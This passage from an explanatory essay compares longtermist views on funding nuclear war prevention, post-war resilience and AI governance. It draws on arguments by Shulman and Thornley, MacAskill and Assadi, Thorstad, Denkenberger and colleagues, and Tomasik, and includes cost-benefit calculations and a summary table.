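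Since there are fewer than 9 billion people, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The cut in risk therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses to judge safety rules, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. The calculation excludes benefits to foreigners and future generations, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

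The weak step is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which is Shulman and Thornley's judgement and which they don't defend in detail. But the nuclear measures don't need to reduce the risk by that much. They include taking land-based missiles off high alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and agreeing not to hack those systems. Shulman and Thornley think these would probably cost no more than $10 billion over the decade. At the same rate of benefit, that is worth spending if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord estimates the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 0.5 per cent per decade, so the measures would need to remove only about one part in 330 of it, or about one part in 66 if the war killed 1 billion people instead of 5 billion.

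That looks achievable, though Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what these measures would do. The argument works even if a nuclear war has no effect on AI, but they accept that it has a limit. They think voters would never support extreme sacrifices for people who don't yet exist, so governments should fund measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, only as far as today's citizens are willing to pay for them.

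### Whether a worse future counts as much as extinction

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the idea that people who care about the long-term future should think only about existential risk. They split the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids one (a different *K* from the one above). If an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the change in value is:

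(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the effect on existential risk, and the second is the trajectory change. Suppose a nuclear war lowers *P* from 90 to 88 per cent and makes the surviving future 5 per cent worse, because the states that build AGI are less democratic. The first term is −0.02 and the second is −0.88 × 0.05, or −0.044. In this example, the loss from the worse trajectory is more than twice the loss from the added existential risk.

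The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, and the result depends on the effect lasting. MacAskill and Assadi argue that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction and that temporary power can lead to permanent power, whereas many people would expect even a world war or a global dictatorship to fade from importance over thousands of years. For example, a dictator who was secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another 20, and reach AGI within them. They also think groups that settle other star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely, so an early division of space could last.

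MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, applies this to catastrophes that leave survivors. He thinks humanity has more than an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that the future will probably be less than a tenth as good as it could be. If the future is 10 per cent as good as it could be, raising that to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing a 20 per cent risk of extinction. A war that lowered it from 10 to 8 per cent would do nearly as much harm as that risk. MacAskill accepts that a smaller catastrophe might warn people about larger ones, but he thinks the benefit is limited, since the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19.

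His own main doubt is about tractability, or how much progress extra work can produce. It is easier to say that a better future would be valuable than to find a project that reliably brings it about.

### Doubts about the distant future

The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much the distant future should count, even for people who accept most longtermist ethics. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, the future is worth only as much as four centuries. Halving this century's risk adds only half a century's value, because humanity would probably die out soon anyway.

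High risk therefore makes prevention less valuable, unless the risk is about to fall sharply. If *r* is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect such a fall.

His argument also applies to lock-in, though he doesn't say so. A bad regime can't outlast the civilisation it rules, so a world that faces a 20 per cent risk every century has little long-term future for lock-in to ruin. People who believe in permanent lock-in usually also believe that AGI could end most other dangers, and the two beliefs could be right or wrong together.

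Other sceptics think nobody can predict such effects. Denkenberger and colleagues themselves warn that the difficulty of forecasting civilisation's long-run path greatly reduces their confidence. If a war seems equally likely to raise AI risk by 5 points or lower it by 5, the expected change is zero. The judgement then depends on the direct harms, which are more than enough reason to prevent the war.

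### What each view would fund

Tomasik would prioritize direct work on AI cooperation over preventing catastrophes in general. The table shows what his view and the other main positions imply. Some entries are inferences, because none of these authors discusses all three kinds of work in detail.

| Position | War prevention | Resilience after a war | AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test | Fund it on the same test, with refuges as an extra if voters agree | Fund it on the same test |
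| MacAskill and Assadi | Worth funding even if extinction is very unlikely | Help democratic institutions survive as well as people | A top priority, especially limits on concentrated power |
| Tomasik | Support it when it costs little | A lower priority | The main priority |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | The best outcome, but already much better funded | The best use of the next few million dollars | Deserves more money in total |
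| Sceptics about long-term effects | Fund it to save lives | Fund it to save lives | Fund it for dangers to people now alive |

The earlier example gives some support to Tomasik's view. If a war would raise AI risk by 5 percentage points and has a 4.8 per cent chance of coming before AGI, preventing every such war would lower AI risk by only about 0.24 points. Work on AI could achieve the same reduction by lowering the risk from 10 to 9.76 per cent. That favours direct work on AI unless war prevention is remarkably easy, or international tension makes AI more dangerous even when no war follows, a possibility Clare couldn't model.

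Counting only deaths among people now alive gives a similar answer if AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. That risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, compared with about 90 million from a 4.8 per cent chance of 1.9 billion extra deaths in a nuclear war. Removing 1 per cent of the AI risk would therefore save about nine times as many people as removing 1 per cent of the war risk. If AI has only a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the two dangers are about equal. The choice of which risk to reduce depends much more on how dangerous AI is than on how a nuclear war would change that danger.

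The value of further work also depends on how much others are already doing. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that the world spends billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, and that it had spent less than $1 million directly on resilient foods for catastrophes. They assumed that each doubling of spending on a problem buys about the same amount of progress, so a dollar does far more good when little has been spent. Bates questioned this because completing half of the research needed to invent a food may feed nobody. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that cheap early research can show which foods are worth developing.

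Saving lives may be reason enough to fund that research. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2016) estimated that losing a tenth of world food production could kill about 500 million people, and that preparation would save lives far more cheaply than the best existing charities do. This claim also comes from people who work on resilient foods, and Bates's doubts about the cost apply to it too, but it doesn't rely on any forecast about AGI or the distant future.

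According to 80,000 Hours, thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks work on preventing war. It thinks direct work on AI, biological weapons or nuclear weapons may do more good than trying to improve relations between great powers in general. It sees more room for people who understand both international conflict and advanced AI. They could work on problems such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, or helping the United States and China manage a crisis over a data centre. If much of the remaining nuclear risk comes from the AI race, such work would reduce both the chance of war and the danger from AI.
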